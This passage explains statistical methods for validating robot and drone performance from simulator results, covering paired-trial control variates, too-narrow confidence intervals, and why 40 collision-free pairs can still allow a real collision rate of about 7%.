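The formula corrects for the simulator's errors, but not for a mismatch between the two sets of scenarios. If the 10,000 simulated rooms are easier than the rooms in which the real drones will fly, the simulated mean is too high, and the paired differences don't reveal it. SureSim's proof requires all scenarios to come from the same distribution, but in the robot-arm experiments the additional objects came from a digital library. The researchers removed object types with no real counterpart, which made the two sets similar but did not make them random samples from the same distribution. This problem is more serious for a drone laboratory with a single room.

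The confidence interval can also be too narrow. Luo and colleagues calculate theirs from a variance estimated on the paired trials, and with few pairs that estimate can be too low. In a SureSim experiment where one simulator stood in for the real world, the control-variate intervals contained the true value less often as the number of simulated runs grew. SureSim uses intervals that are valid for any number of trials. *Beyond Binary Success*, which applies the paired estimator to fine manipulation by robot arms, gives a simple method of this kind. It calculates one interval for the mean difference and another for the simulated mean, assigns about 90% of the permitted error probability to the first, and adds the two intervals. For example, if the mean difference lies between −0.17 and 0.01 and the simulated mean between 0.95 and 0.97, real performance lies between 0.78 and 0.98.

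*X4Val* (2026) extends control variates to data in which the real runs have no matching simulated runs, using a neural network trained to stand in for the missing pairs. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) combines simulator results with a sequential method, so a tester could stop the real flights as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. The paper demonstrates the method on synthetic examples.

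All these methods estimate averages, and Luo and colleagues say that theirs does not cover the rare, severe cases that matter most for safety. Suppose drones collide in 0.1% of simulated flights, and in 40 paired trials neither the simulated nor the real drones collide. Every difference is zero, so a standard deviation calculated from the pairs is also zero, and the estimate of 0.1% appears almost exact. But

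$$\text{real collision rate} \;\le\; \text{simulated collision rate} + q,$$

where $q$ is the share of scenarios in which the real drones collide and the simulated ones don't. Forty pairs without such a case are compatible with a $q$ of up to 7.2%. The real collision rate could therefore be as high as 7.3%, some 70 times the simulated rate. Reducing the limit on $q$ to 1% would take 299 pairs without such a case, however many flights the testers simulate.
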